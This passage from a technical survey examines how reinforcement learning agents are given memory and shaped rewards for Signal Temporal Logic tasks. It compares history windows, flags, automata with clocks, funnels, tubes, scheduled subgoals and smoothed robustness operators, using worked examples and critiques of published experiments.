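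The best action can also depend on the time left in the episode. Aksaray and colleagues point out that an agent just outside its goal has to enter at once if one step remains, but can go elsewhere first if the episode has only begun. They replace robustness with a sum of exponential rewards and then leave the remaining time out of their policy. This is a simplification, since the best action can still change near the end when rewards are summed over a fixed number of steps.

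### Storing the recent past

The most direct remedy is to treat a piece of the trajectory as the state. Aksaray and colleagues do this for formulas of the form F[0,T] φ or G[0,T] φ, where φ contains at most one further layer of "eventually" and "always". Their agent's state consists of its current position and the positions before it, τ in all:

τ = ⌈horizon of φ / length of a time step⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. The resulting decision problem is called a τ-MDP, after Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each step adds a new position to the stored piece and drops the oldest, so the next piece depends only on the current one and the action. The score of φ depends only on the stored piece, so the per-step reward is Markovian too.

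The memory a policy needs depends only on the horizon of the inner formula φ. An agent that must enter a region at some point in 1,000 steps needs no history, because φ is then a plain predicate and τ is 1. A long wait inside φ does require history, so "reach A, then reach B within 100 steps" needs 101 stored states.

The number of states in a table grows exponentially with the length of the window. In Aksaray and colleagues' patrol task between two regions of a 4 × 4 grid, the window was two steps long, so τ was 3 and each state was a sequence of three successive cells. The robot could stay put or move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, which allows 100 possible pairs of successive cells and 676 possible triples. Each further step multiplies the number by nearly seven, so a ten-step window would need 3.3 billion states.

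A neural network needs no table, so its input grows only in proportion to τ. A cart-pole state has four numbers, so a 30-step window gives the network 124 inputs. But the network has to learn which inputs matter, and that thousands of histories require the same action. Ikemoto and Ushio note that learning becomes difficult when τ is large.

### Flags for partial success

Most of a stored piece is irrelevant to the formula. In the patrol task, the agent only needs to know how recently it visited each region, not its exact route between them. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) therefore replaces the stored piece with the current state and one flag for each "eventually" or "always" inside the formula.

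For "eventually", the flag works as a countdown. It jumps to its highest value whenever the condition holds, drops by one notch at every step without it, and expires when the last success leaves the window. For "always", the flag counts up while the condition holds without interruption and returns to its lowest value when the condition fails. In the patrol task each flag has four values: the visit was now, one step ago, two steps ago, or longer ago. Together with the cell they give at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 states. The same count for longer windows shows the difference:

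| Window, in steps | Stored pieces of trajectory | Cell and two flags, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 676 | 256 |
| 5 | 217,156 | 784 |
| 10 | 3.3 billion | 2,304 |
| 30 | about 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 16,384 |

Ikemoto and Ushio extend the idea to continuous states. They scale every flag to a number between −0.5 and 0.5 and feed the scaled flags to a neural network along with the current state.

The method covers a narrower class of formulas, those with an outer "eventually" or "always" around conditions joined by "and" or "or", each with a single temporal operator. Even within this class, Ikemoto and Ushio establish the Markov property only when all the inner intervals end at the end of the window. To see why, suppose a window has eight states and one condition concerns only the first four. When the window moves on by a step, its fifth state becomes its fourth. Neither that condition's flag nor the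 current state records whether the condition held there, so the agent can't compute the next flag.

That requirement excludes even "reach A, then reach B within ten steps", because A must hold at the first step of the window, while B may hold at any of its eleven steps. A countdown from the last visit to A would be enough for this task, but an engineer has to find such a solution separately for each formula.

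Flags also record only whether a condition held, not by what margin. This is enough for Ikemoto and Ushio, whose reward depends only on whether φ is satisfied, but not for a robustness reward. Suppose the reward is the best goal margin of the last three steps, and two agents have the histories 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2. Their current margins, best margins and flags are all equal. If the next margin is 0.1 for both, the 0.5 drops out of the window, and the first agent gets 0.2 while the second gets 0.3. An agent with a robustness reward therefore has to remember lower margins that may become the maximum later.

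### Letting a network decide what to keep

A recurrent neural network has built-in memory. At each step it combines the current state x_t with a list of numbers h_{t−1}, called the hidden state, to produce a new hidden state h_t, from which it computes the action. *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) uses this design because a controller for an STL formula generally has to depend on all states so far. The design doesn't restrict the formula, but the network has to learn what to store during training, since the engineer doesn't specify it.

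A recurrent network can learn the memory a policy needs if the training signal is good. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (2020) trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent network, with two layers of 64 units. Over a 20-step horizon, a robot had to visit region A or B between steps 1 and 10 and region C between steps 11 and 20, while avoiding an obstacle. The network succeeded in 99.5 percent of tests from 1,000 random starting positions with extra obstacles placed at random. On a patrol task with a ten-step horizon, it succeeded every time.

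The network learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. An optimizer with a model of the robot first computed several hundred successful trajectories, and the network learned to copy the optimizer's action at every step. A separate safety filter corrected any action that would have led to a collision. The results show that a small LSTM can hold the necessary memory over 10 to 20 steps, but not whether it can learn to do so from a robustness reward alone. Liu and colleagues name reinforcement learning as future work.

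Engineers often use a simpler alternative, observation stacking, which gives an ordinary network the last k observations as input. This resembles the τ-MDP, except that the engineer chooses k for convenience instead of deriving it from the formula. If k is too small, the input omits earlier events that still affect the formula's value.

### Stages and clocks

A compact memory has long existed for tasks without time limits. A formula in linear temporal logic, which has no numerical deadlines, can be translated into an automaton, a finite set of locations with rules for moving between them. For "reach A, then B, and stay safe", four locations are enough: A not yet reached, A reached, both reached in order, and failed. The policy takes the current location as input along with the robot's state. The reward machines of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues work this way, with the stage of the task as an extra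 observation.

Deadlines complicate this because a stage such as "A reached" doesn't record when A was reached. In the cart-pole task of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the rule against getting stuck depends on whether the cart has spent 300 steps in a row on the left. The stage doesn't include that count, so an agent needs another observation to know how soon the episode will end. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest adding the scores of short formulas to the observation for events of this kind.

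*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) avoids part of the problem by fixing in advance when the agent should reach each subgoal (see the next section). The agent then needs to remember only the time, its progress through the subgoals and which constraints it has broken.

Bozkurt and colleagues' 2026 method builds the clock into the automaton. In 2025, *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, which Bozkurt also co-wrote, held that a compact automaton memory could not resolve the history dependence of STL. The 2026 method overcomes this limit by letting the memory grow. It keeps a list whose entries each contain a clock value and a set of weights over the automaton's locations. When an event starts a deadline, the method adds an entry with its clock at zero. If the required condition comes true in time, the entry's weight moves to an accepting location,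 and otherwise to a rejecting one. The reward at each step is proportional to the total weight in accepting locations. Since the policy observes the whole list, the reward depends only on the policy's observations.

The weights depend on the margin, which is how far inside a region the agent is. In the experiments, the share of weight that moves into an accepting location rises from zero at the region's edge to 100% one unit inside, so the agent gains by going deeper until it reaches that depth. Bozkurt and colleagues aim to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula rather than average robustness, and a later section discusses this choice. They prove that a policy with the highest possible return, 1, satisfies the formula with probability 1.

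The list can in principle grow without limit, since time is a real number and any number of deadlines can run at once. The implementation allows 50 entries and treats any weight beyond that as a failure. A formula that starts many overlapping deadlines could therefore make a good policy look bad.

### A test with and without a deadline

Bozkurt and colleagues compared this memory with stacking and an LSTM in five simulated environments from Gymnasium, a standard library for reinforcement learning. One was cart-pole, and the other four involved robot arms or a robotic hand. In each environment they tracked one horizontal position x, such as the cart's or a fingertip's, and rescaled it so that the same regions applied in all five. They removed the environments' own rewards. An episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if x left the safe range.

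The easier formula required the agent to reach x > 3, then x < −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The harder one added that after every visit to either target, x must return to the central region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps:

G( (x > 3 ∨ x < −3) → F[0,30](−2 < x < 2) )

(The inequalities printed for the central region contradict its description and could never hold together, but this must be a misprint, because agents did satisfy the formula.)

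The baselines saw the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, or used an LSTM with 256 units. All received the online robustness score as their reward at every step. Every method trained using proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds.

On the easier formula, the automaton method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 in most environments. It beat the baselines in every environment except Fetch, one of the robot arms, where the baselines were competitive. With the deadline added, the baselines fell far behind, while the automaton method still reached or came close to a satisfaction rate of 1. Bozkurt and colleagues published these results only as learning curves, so readers have to estimate the gap from the graphs.

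They attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning a deadline from past observations with robustness as the only reward. Missing information can't explain the whole drop. A stack of 5 observations is too short to retain the first target or the deadline, and a stack of 50 covers the deadline but may lose the first target. A stack of 500 covers the entire episode, so that agent had all the information it needed to compute the score. It still did badly on the harder formula, so either its network failed to extract the relevant facts or the reward was poorly suited to learning the task.

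The reward is a plausible cause. If the online score is the score of the trajectory so far, an agent that stays near the centre gets −3 at every step, because it has reached neither target. With PPO's default discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about −298 over 500 steps. An agent that leaves the safe range after ten steps ends the episode with a total of about −29. As with the earlier negative running scores, leaving the safe range early therefore gives a higher return than staying inside it, until the agent discovers how to complete the task. The automaton method's rewards are never negative, so its agents avoid this problem for a reason unrelated to memory.

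The comparison therefore changes two things at once. Testing the automaton's memory with the robustness reward, and a stack or an LSTM with the automaton's reward, would have separated their effects. A handwritten memory would also have been a useful comparison. For this formula, the stage of the task and one countdown are enough to track satisfaction, because a single return to the centre meets every deadline still running. Without these comparisons, the experiment supports the complete method over the usual way of training on robustness, but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better memory.

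One variant isolates the effect of grading the reward by margin: it moves weight all at once when a predicate becomes true, however narrowly. In these tasks, its satisfaction rates were close to those of the graded version, but its trajectories usually had smaller margins.

Training also lasted only 400,000 steps, or 800 episodes if each ran its full length, which is not much for a network with 500 past values among its inputs. The curves show which method learns faster, but the baselines might have caught up with more training.

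The reported robustness averages also need careful reading. Scores can't exceed 1.5, which is reached at x = 4.5 and x = −4.5, halfway between the edge of a target and the edge of the safe range, but they have no lower limit. To keep a few very bad runs from dominating the average, Bozkurt and colleagues set every negative score to zero. A policy that scores 1.5 half the time and −3 otherwise then averages 0.75 instead of −0.75, and ranks above a policy that always scores 0.6. The clipped average equals the satisfaction rate times the average score of the successful runs, so for an agent that often fails it mostly reflects the satisfaction rate. It also hides any progress a baseline makes from bad failures to near misses, which is part of what its reward trained it to do. Clipping doesn't affect the satisfaction rates, but before averaging, both sets of curves went through a filter that replaces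 each value with the highest one nearby, which hides brief collapses in performance.

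## Rewards from time-varying bounds and scheduled subgoals

A policy needs memory partly because an STL formula doesn't specify exactly when events should happen. If the engineer decides beforehand that the robot should be in region A at step 35, the robot's position and the time are enough to tell whether it is on schedule. Several methods base rewards on such decisions. They still define success by the formula, but the reward at most steps depends on the current state and time rather than the robustness of the whole trajectory.

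### A rising lower bound

The idea of a time-varying bound comes from control theory. *Prescribed Performance Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) describes a control law that keeps the robustness of a simple formula above a bound that rises over time. *Prescribed Performance Control Guided Policy Improvement for Satisfying Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2019) brought this approach into policy learning, with the formula as a constraint and a separate cost to minimize. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a reward. Their method needs no model of the system and works with limited actuators, but it loses the guarantee of the original control law.

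The method takes the condition ψ inside an "eventually" or "always". Since ψ contains no temporal operators of its own, its robustness ρ_ψ(x_t) depends only on the current state. If ρ_max is the highest value it can reach, the lower bound at step t is

ℓ(t) = ρ_max − w(t), with w(t) = (w₀ − w_∞)e^{−λt} + w_∞

The width w shrinks over time, so the space between the bound and ρ_max looks like a funnel. At the start it is wide enough to include every state. The engineer chooses λ so that the bound reaches zero at a time t\*. For "always ψ between a and b", t\* is a. For "eventually ψ between a and b", it can be any time in the interval. The reward is the height above the bound:

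r_t = ρ_ψ(x_t) − ℓ(t)

An agent that stays above the bound at every step satisfies the formula. For the robot from the five-step example, suppose the goal disc has a radius of 0.5 m, the robot can get at most 5.5 m away from it, t\* is 4 and w_∞ is 0.1:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal margin | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Lower bound | −5.5 | −2.61 | −1.14 | −0.38 | 0 |
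| Reward | 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

The robot stays above the bound and earns 4.13. But the failed run that stops ten centimetres short, with margins −3, −1.5, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, earns 4.53 despite ending below the bound. The bound depends only on time, so it adds the same total to every run of the same length. Like potential-based shaping, it doesn't change the ranking of policies, which here depends on the sum of the goal margins.

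This makes one of Saxena and colleagues' results hard to interpret. A simulated robot had to stay within 2 units of one point from step 900 to 1,300 and within 2 units of another from step 1,600 to 2,000. It learned the task with the funnel and failed when trained on ρ_ψ alone. If all training episodes had the same length, both rewards had the same best policy, and the funnel may have made that policy easier to learn. If episodes could end early, the funnel may instead have removed an incentive to end them, because without it, rewards far from the target are negative. The published comparison shows one trajectory for each reward, which is too little evidence to choose between these explanations or rule out luck.

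The bound does affect the ranking when two requirements overlap in time. The agent earns the smaller of the two rewards, each measured from its own bound, so the bounds affect which requirement determines the reward at each step. Saxena and colleagues used this reward to train a wheeled robot to avoid obstacles for 100 seconds while reaching one goal in the first 50 seconds and another between 50 and 90 seconds. They then ran the policy on a real robot.

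On the task of staying within 1 unit of a point for 200 steps, the funnel agent reached a robustness of 0.938, compared with 0.102 for the flag agent, after almost the same training time. The flag agent's low margin is expected because its reward ignores margins. Robustness here is the lowest margin over all steps, including the first, so the funnel agent must have started within 0.062 units of the point, which made the task very easy.

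Because the funnel never widens again, the agent has to keep ψ true from t\* until the interval ends, which turns "eventually" into "reach and stay". A delivery robot with a window from 10 to 60 seconds and t\* at 20 would have to wait at the door for 40 seconds. The method also can't handle a rule such as "whenever the trigger rises, settle within 600 time units", because nobody knows beforehand when the bound should start to rise.

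### A tube around a planned path

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, bounds the robot's state instead of a score. A spatiotemporal tube assigns a region of the state space to every time step. A tube is defined as valid for a formula only if every trajectory that stays inside it has positive robustness, and therefore satisfies the formula, however deeply the formula nests its operators.

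If the region is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at step t is

k( r(t) − ‖x_t − c(t)‖ )

where k is a positive constant and ‖x_t − c(t)‖ is the distance from the state to the centre. The reward is highest at the centre, zero at the wall and negative outside. The policy needs only the state and the time as input. A second version uses a box with an upper and a lower limit for each coordinate, and adds up the weighted distances to the nearer limits.

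As with the funnel, part of this reward doesn't depend on what the agent does. In episodes of fixed length, the radius adds the same total to every run, so the agent learns to minimise its average distance from the centre line. That usually keeps it inside the tube, but not always. With k = 1 and a radius of 1, a run that stays 0.9 from the centre for ten steps never leaves the tube and earns 1, while a run that spends nine steps at the centre and one step at a distance of 3 leaves the tube but earns 9 − 2 = 7.

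Jagabathula and colleagues trained agents for three simulated systems:

| System | Task | Building the tube | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Stay in one region from 15 to 20 s, reach another between 33 and 35 s, avoid obstacles | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
| Cart-pole | Swing the pole up within 5 s and keep it up, with the cart in one region from 10 to 12 s and in another from 18 to 20 s | about 25 s | about 15 minutes |
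| Spacecraft | Reach one of two regions between 7 and 8 s and a goal between 14 and 15 s, avoid an obstacle | 0.91 s | about 15 minutes |

The spacecraft agent kept its control input within the 700 Nm limit, which an existing analytical controller exceeded. The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when it had to be in the first region. Jagabathula and colleagues report that the agent still satisfied the formula, and they count its recovery as an advantage because analytical controllers can break down completely outside the tube. They acknowledge that an excursion could cause a collision in a safety-critical system. The box reward makes excursions more likely to be worthwhile for the agent, since a well-centred pole can make up for a cart that is slightly outside its tube. The evidence consists of example trajectories, with no success rates or comparisons with agents trained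 on other rewards.

Building the tube resolves most of the formula's difficulty, since it settles the order and timing of visits, the route around obstacles and the choice between alternatives. It also requires a map of all the regions before training starts. *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (2025) gives the method for the box version. For the ball version, Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, write the centre and radius as functions of time with unknown coefficients. A solver looks for coefficients that keep the radius above a minimum and the formula's robustness positive inside the tube. It can test only a finite sample of points, so the robustness at those points must be high enough that it cannot fall below zero between them.

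The proof behind the ball version seems to have a gap. Each sampled trajectory keeps the same relative position in the tube, such as halfway between the centre and the left wall. Checking these trajectories is enough for "always" but may not be enough for "eventually". Suppose the goal covers the left half of the tube at step 1 and the right half at step 2. A robot that stays on one side visits the goal, but one that moves from right to left misses it. The problem does not arise if the whole tube lies inside the goal at some step.

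The construction also ignores motor limits, so a tube may move faster than the robot can. When that happens, no amount of training will keep the robot inside the tube, because the learned policy respects those limits. Das, Choudhury and Jagtap name accounting for motor limits as future work.

### Scheduled subgoals

TGPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, doesn't fix one schedule before training. It splits a formula into tasks of two kinds: reach a region at a certain step, or maintain a condition throughout a certain interval. Each "eventually" gets a time variable, which can take any value in its interval, and nested operators count from the times of the operators around them. For example,

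F[0,50]( A ∧ F[10,30] G[0,5] B )

becomes a visit to A at a step τ₁ between 0 and 50, and a stay in B that begins τ₂ steps later, with τ₂ between 10 and 30. If τ₁ is 40 and τ₂ is 20, the robot has to be in A at step 40 and in B from step 60 to step 65.

The policy receives the schedule as an input, along with the time and flags for progress and broken constraints, so a single network learns to follow many schedules. The reward at each step has four terms:

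- 0.5 times the margin of the current subgoal, which tells the agent how far away it is
- 20 for completing a subgoal
- 20 if all subgoals are complete and no constraint is broken
- −3 if a constraint is broken (−3.5 or −1.5 in two of the environments)

At the last step the agent also receives the robustness score of the whole formula.

TGPO looks for good schedules with a random search guided by the critic, the network that PPO already trains to predict returns. The search repeatedly moves one of the schedule's times by one step. It accepts every change that raises the critic's prediction, and accepts a change that lowers it by d with probability e^{−d}. During training, half of the schedules are random, 40 percent come from this search and the rest are earlier schedules that scored well. On a simple point robot, this mixture reached a success rate of 88.99 percent, compared with 80.33 percent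 for random schedules alone and 53.79 percent for the search alone. The search alone probably did worst because an untrained critic predicts returns poorly.

Meng and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments: the point robot, a car-like robot, a robot arm with seven joints, a quadrotor and a four-legged "ant". Each environment had ten formulas, half of them with deeper nesting, and every method trained with seven random seeds. TGPO succeeded in 86.46 percent of tests on the quadrotor and 61.57 percent on the ant, where most of the other methods stayed below 10 percent. The other methods had ten attempts from each starting state, of which only the one with the highest robustness counted, while TGPO had one, which makes its lead more impressive. On the ant, all methods only chose waypoints for a walking policy trained beforehand, so none of them had to learn to walk.

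An ablation on the point robot removed parts of the method:

| Memory in the state | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness alone | 11.73% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, violation | 46.85% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, violation, progress | 49.80% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, violation, distance | 84.59% |
| Time only | Robustness, violation, distance | 47.51% |
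| None | Robustness, violation, distance | 11.43% |
| Full method | All terms | 88.99% |

The distance term makes the largest difference. It is the STL margin of a single predicate, the one that matters at the current time. The schedule selects this predicate, whereas robustness selects one by taking minimums and maximums. The memory flags matter about as much as the distance term, since removing them while keeping the same reward lowers the result by 37 points. The last gain, from 84.59 to 88.99 percent, is smaller than the variation between seeds.

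The 11.73 percent figure understates how well robustness can work as a reward. The flags record progress on the assigned schedule, but the robustness score counts a visit at any permitted time. An agent that reaches A at an unscheduled step sees no change in its flags, although its score may depend on that visit. In the same environment, a version of the τ-MDP that saw the whole trajectory and received only the final robustness score succeeded in 84.11 percent of tests, helped by its ten attempts. So robustness alone can work on an easy system with suitable memory, although this version did far worse in the other four environments. The training method also matters. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) used a differentiable simulator to compute how each action changes a smoothed robustness score. On five of six tasks, their policies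 beat reinforcement learning agents trained with dense rewards designed for each task.

### What a schedule costs

A tube allows only one way of doing a task. In the spacecraft example, the formula allows a path through either of two intermediate regions, but a tube leads through only one of them. If a disturbance pushes the spacecraft towards the other region, the agent loses reward for going there, even if finishing the task that way would be easier.

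TGPO is less restrictive. For an ant that had to visit two regions in any order, the critic rated two separate groups of schedules highly, one for each order. But the agent chooses its schedule at the start and must keep to it. Under the published rules, a visit counts only if the robot is in the region at exactly the scheduled step. A robot due in A at step 35 that arrives at step 36 gets no credit and can't move on to its next subgoal, although the formula may allow the visit until step 160. TGPO also excludes "or" and formulas of the form "always eventually", and Meng and colleagues tested it with no more than five time variables. The automaton rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues cover all of STL without a preset schedule or tube, because their clocks start when events happen.

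Choosing the weights brings back part of the hand design that a formula was supposed to replace. Meng and colleagues used three different violation penalties across their five environments, and the size of a penalty affects what the agent learns. The flag for a broken constraint never resets, so the penalty continues until the end of the episode. A collision at step 10 of 100 reduces the total reward by about 270 points, but one at step 96 reduces it by 15. If the robot can reach its last subgoal in time only by cutting through an obstacle at step 96, doing so would gain it 20 points for the subgoal and lose it 15 for the collision. The formula fails either way, and the agent gets more reward by hitting the obstacle unless the final robustness score outweighs the difference.

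## Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Tubes and schedules reward something simpler than the robustness score. Other work keeps the score but replaces its minimums and maximums with smooth approximations. This approach began with optimizers that improve a plan by following the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each number the optimizer can adjust.

### One margin gets the whole gradient

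The five-step trajectory scores 0.1 because of its obstacle margin at step 2. If that margin rises slightly, the score rises by the same amount, so the score's derivative with respect to that margin is 1. Small changes in the other nine margins have no effect, so the derivatives with respect to them are 0. Kogkalidis (2026) points out in *Backward through Time, Algebraically* that only one predicate at one moment receives a nonzero gradient, however long the recording and however complicated the formula.

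An optimizer adjusts actions rather than margins. The robot's position at step 2 depends on its actions at steps 0 and 1, so only those two get a gradient. The actions at steps 2 and 3 get none, although they could take the robot deeper into the goal. Near-ties cause another problem. A robot in a widening gap between two obstacles could gain clearance by moving towards the wide end, but near the midline the gradient mostly points away from whichever obstacle is nearer, so an optimizer can bounce from side to side and make little progress.

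### Rewards that an algorithm only samples

These problems matter when training differentiates the formula itself. This requires a model of the system, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where u_t is the action and f can be a set of physical equations or a neural network fitted to data. Backpropagation through time then applies the chain rule from the score to the margins, from the margins to the states, from each state back through f to all earlier actions, and from the actions to the policy's parameters.

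Model-free reinforcement learning doesn't work this way. The algorithm runs the policy, receives a number, and never needs the derivative of that number. In its simplest form, the gradient of the expected score J is

∇J = E[ R · (∇ log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + …) ]

where E is the average over episodes, R is the score of an episode, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The derivatives concern only these probabilities. R can be a minimum, or even just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the policy picks its actions partly at random, the expected score usually changes smoothly with the policy's parameters even if R itself jumps. Some algorithms do follow the gradient of a critic, but the critic is a neural network, so it is differentiable whether or not the reward is.

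The main argument for smoothing therefore doesn't apply to rewards that an algorithm only samples, but a weaker one does. A smoothed score also responds to margins other than the smallest, so it can reflect progress that the exact score doesn't. Whether this helps depends on how strongly the score responds to those other margins and on the errors smoothing introduces.

### Two smooth replacements

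The most common replacement is log-sum-exp, the approximation from which Aksaray and colleagues derived their exponential rewards. The alternative is an exponentially weighted average, often called softmax, in which larger numbers get larger weights. For m numbers a₁ to a_m and a constant k:

| Operator | Formula | Compared with the exact value | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp maximum | (1/k) log(e^{ka₁} + … + e^{ka_m}) | never below | log m / k |
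| Log-sum-exp minimum | −(1/k) log(e^{−ka₁} + … + e^{−ka_m}) | never above | log m / k |
| Weighted-average maximum | (a₁e^{ka₁} + … + a_me^{ka_m}) / (e^{ka₁} + … + e^{ka_m}) | never above | s / (1 + e^{kg}/(m−1)) |
| Weighted-average minimum | (a₁e^{−ka₁} + … + a_me^{−ka_m}) / (e^{−ka₁} + … + e^{−ka_m}) | never below | s / (1 + e^{kg}/(m−1)) |

Here log is the natural logarithm, s is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers, and g is the gap between the extreme value and the number closest to it. All four come closer to the exact value as k grows.

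The bound for log-sum-exp follows from factoring the largest number out of the sum. This gives that number plus (1/k) log(1 + …), where the dots stand for m − 1 terms of at most 1 each. The logarithm therefore lies between 0 and log m, and it reaches log m when all the numbers are equal. The same calculation with the signs flipped shows that the smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) prints the bound for the minimum with the wrong sign. For two margins of 0, the formula gives −log 2 / k, which is below the true minimum of 0.

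In the five-step example, the conjunction had to combine a goal score of 0.3 with an obstacle score of 0.1. The exact minimum is 0.1. The log-sum-exp minimum is

−log(e^{−0.3} + e^{−0.1}) ≈ −0.50 at k = 1
−(1/10) log(e^{−3} + e^{−1}) ≈ 0.087 at k = 10

At k = 1, the score is negative even though both requirements hold. At k = 10, the sign is correct and the error is small. Each requirement's share of the gradient is its term in the sum divided by the total. The obstacle gets 88 percent and the goal 12 percent at k = 10, compared with 55 and 45 percent at k = 1. Lowering k therefore makes the gradient more even but the score less accurate.

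This also shows how little a model-free agent gains from smoothing. If the robot goes 10 cm deeper into the goal, the exact score stays at 0.1, while the smoothed score at k = 10 rises from 0.087 to 0.095. The reward increases by only 0.8 cm for 10 cm of progress, and ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide a difference that small.

The weighted average can fall when one of its inputs rises. Suppose a robot visits its goal twice, with margins of 0.3 and 0.1. At k = 10, the weighted-average maximum is 0.276. If the second margin improves to 0.15, the score falls to 0.273, because the extra weight on the weaker visit lowers the average more than the larger margin raises it. Kogkalidis found this failure with an automated search for counterexamples. It affects sampled rewards as much as gradients, since an agent would receive slightly more reward by making its second visit worse.

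### Errors grow with the window and the nesting

The error bound (log m)/k grows slowly with the number of terms m, but over a long window the error can still turn a positive score negative. Suppose a robot keeps exactly 10 cm away from an obstacle throughout the window of an "always". With log-sum-exp at k = 10, the score is 0.1 − (log m)/10, which is already negative for a window of three steps and falls to −0.36 for 100 steps.

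"Eventually" has the opposite error. A robot that parks 10 cm outside its goal scores −0.1 + (log m)/10 after m steps, which is positive from the third step. After 100 steps it scores 0.36, more than a robot that enters the goal once to a depth of 30 cm and otherwise stays far away. Parking inside the goal would score even higher, but if the goal is hard to enter, a reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to stop outside it and collect a score that indicates success.

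Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, give rules for bounding the error of a whole formula. They track how far the smoothed score can lie above the exact one, and separately how far below. At each operator, they take the largest errors of its subformulas and add the operator's own. The formula from the scheduling example,

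F[0,50]( A ∧ F[10,30] G[0,5] B )

contains two "eventually" operators over 51 and 21 steps, an "always" over 6 steps and an "and" of two parts. If A and B are single predicates, log-sum-exp can overestimate the score by up to (log 51 + log 21)/k and underestimate it by up to (log 6 + log 2)/k. At k = 10, these are 0.70 and 0.25. With margins in metres, a trajectory that misses the requirement by more than half a metre could still get a positive score.

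The engineer can use the bound to choose k before training. To keep the error of a single 100-step window below 1 cm, k must be at least log 100 / 0.01, or about 460. At that value, a margin only 2 cm above the minimum gets one ten-thousandth of the minimum's share of the gradient, so the smoothed score has almost the same problem as the exact one. Welikala and colleagues also allow a different k at each level of the formula, which helps when some parts have much larger margins than others.

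### What smoothing did for an optimizer

Pant, Abbas and Mangharam introduced log-sum-exp smoothing for robustness in *Smooth Operator* (2017). They used metric temporal logic and also smoothed the distance function that defines the margins. They proved that the smoothed score differs from the exact one by at most δ, which depends on the formula and k but not on the trajectory. To guarantee success, they require the smoothed score to be at least δ rather than 0.

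They tested the same optimizer with the exact score and with the smoothed score. In one task, a heating system had to keep a room between 22 and 28 °C from hour 10 to hour 19. The best possible score is 3, for a constant 25 °C. From 100 random starting states, the optimizer averaged 2.99 with the smoothed score and −0.15 with the exact score, which also took minutes instead of seconds.

In the other task, two quadrotors had to reach a zone while obeying altitude rules and avoiding an obstacle and each other. From each of three starting plans, the optimizer reached an exact robustness of 0.37 when it used the smoothed score and 0.18 when it used the exact one. With the exact score, it stopped with one quadrotor barely inside the target zone, although there was room to go deeper. Pant and colleagues suspect it got stuck at a kink. The smoothed score of the better plan was 0.41, an overestimate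 of 0.04.

These results are good evidence that smoothing helps when an optimizer has the equations of motion. They don't show whether it helps in a reward, because none of them involve learning from sampled episodes.

### Choosing errors that point the same way

Log-sum-exp is unsound because it overestimates the maximum and underestimates the minimum, so the sign of the result doesn't guarantee that the formula is satisfied or violated. In *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) kept the log-sum-exp minimum but used the weighted average for the maximum, so that both operators err downwards. A positive result then guarantees satisfaction, though a negative one still doesn't guarantee violation.

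The proof that the smoothed score never exceeds the exact score is by induction on the formula. At the predicates, the two scores are equal. Suppose that every subformula of an "and" has a smoothed score no higher than its exact score. Lowering the inputs of a minimum can't raise it, so the minimum of the smoothed scores is no higher than the minimum of the exact scores. The smooth minimum is lower still, so the smoothed score of the "and" is also no higher than its exact score. The same argument covers "or", "always", "eventually" and "until". Only "not" would turn an underestimate into an overestimate, so the engineer first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates. A positive smoothed score then proves that the trajectory satisfies the formula, whatever the value of k.

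A negative score is still inconclusive, as the conjunction that scored −0.50 shows. Welikala and colleagues add the reverse pairing, in which both operators overestimate, so a negative score guarantees a violation. This suits falsification, which searches for genuine failures. They also describe a version that uses a weighted average for each operator. As k approaches zero, every minimum and maximum in this version becomes a plain average, so an optimizer works on typical margins instead of the worst one.

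Here are all four versions for the original five-step run, whose exact score is 0.1, and for the run that cuts the corner, whose exact score is −0.2:

| Minimum | Maximum | What the sign proves | Original run, k = 1 | Original run, k = 10 | Corner cut, k = 1 | Corner cut, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | nothing | −1.03 | 0.086 | −1.14 | −0.201 |
| Log-sum-exp | Weighted average | positive: satisfied | −1.26 | 0.079 | −1.35 | −0.201 |
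| Weighted average | Log-sum-exp | negative: violated | 0.74 | 0.140 | 0.59 | −0.196 |
| Weighted average | Weighted average | nothing | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0.11 | −0.194 |

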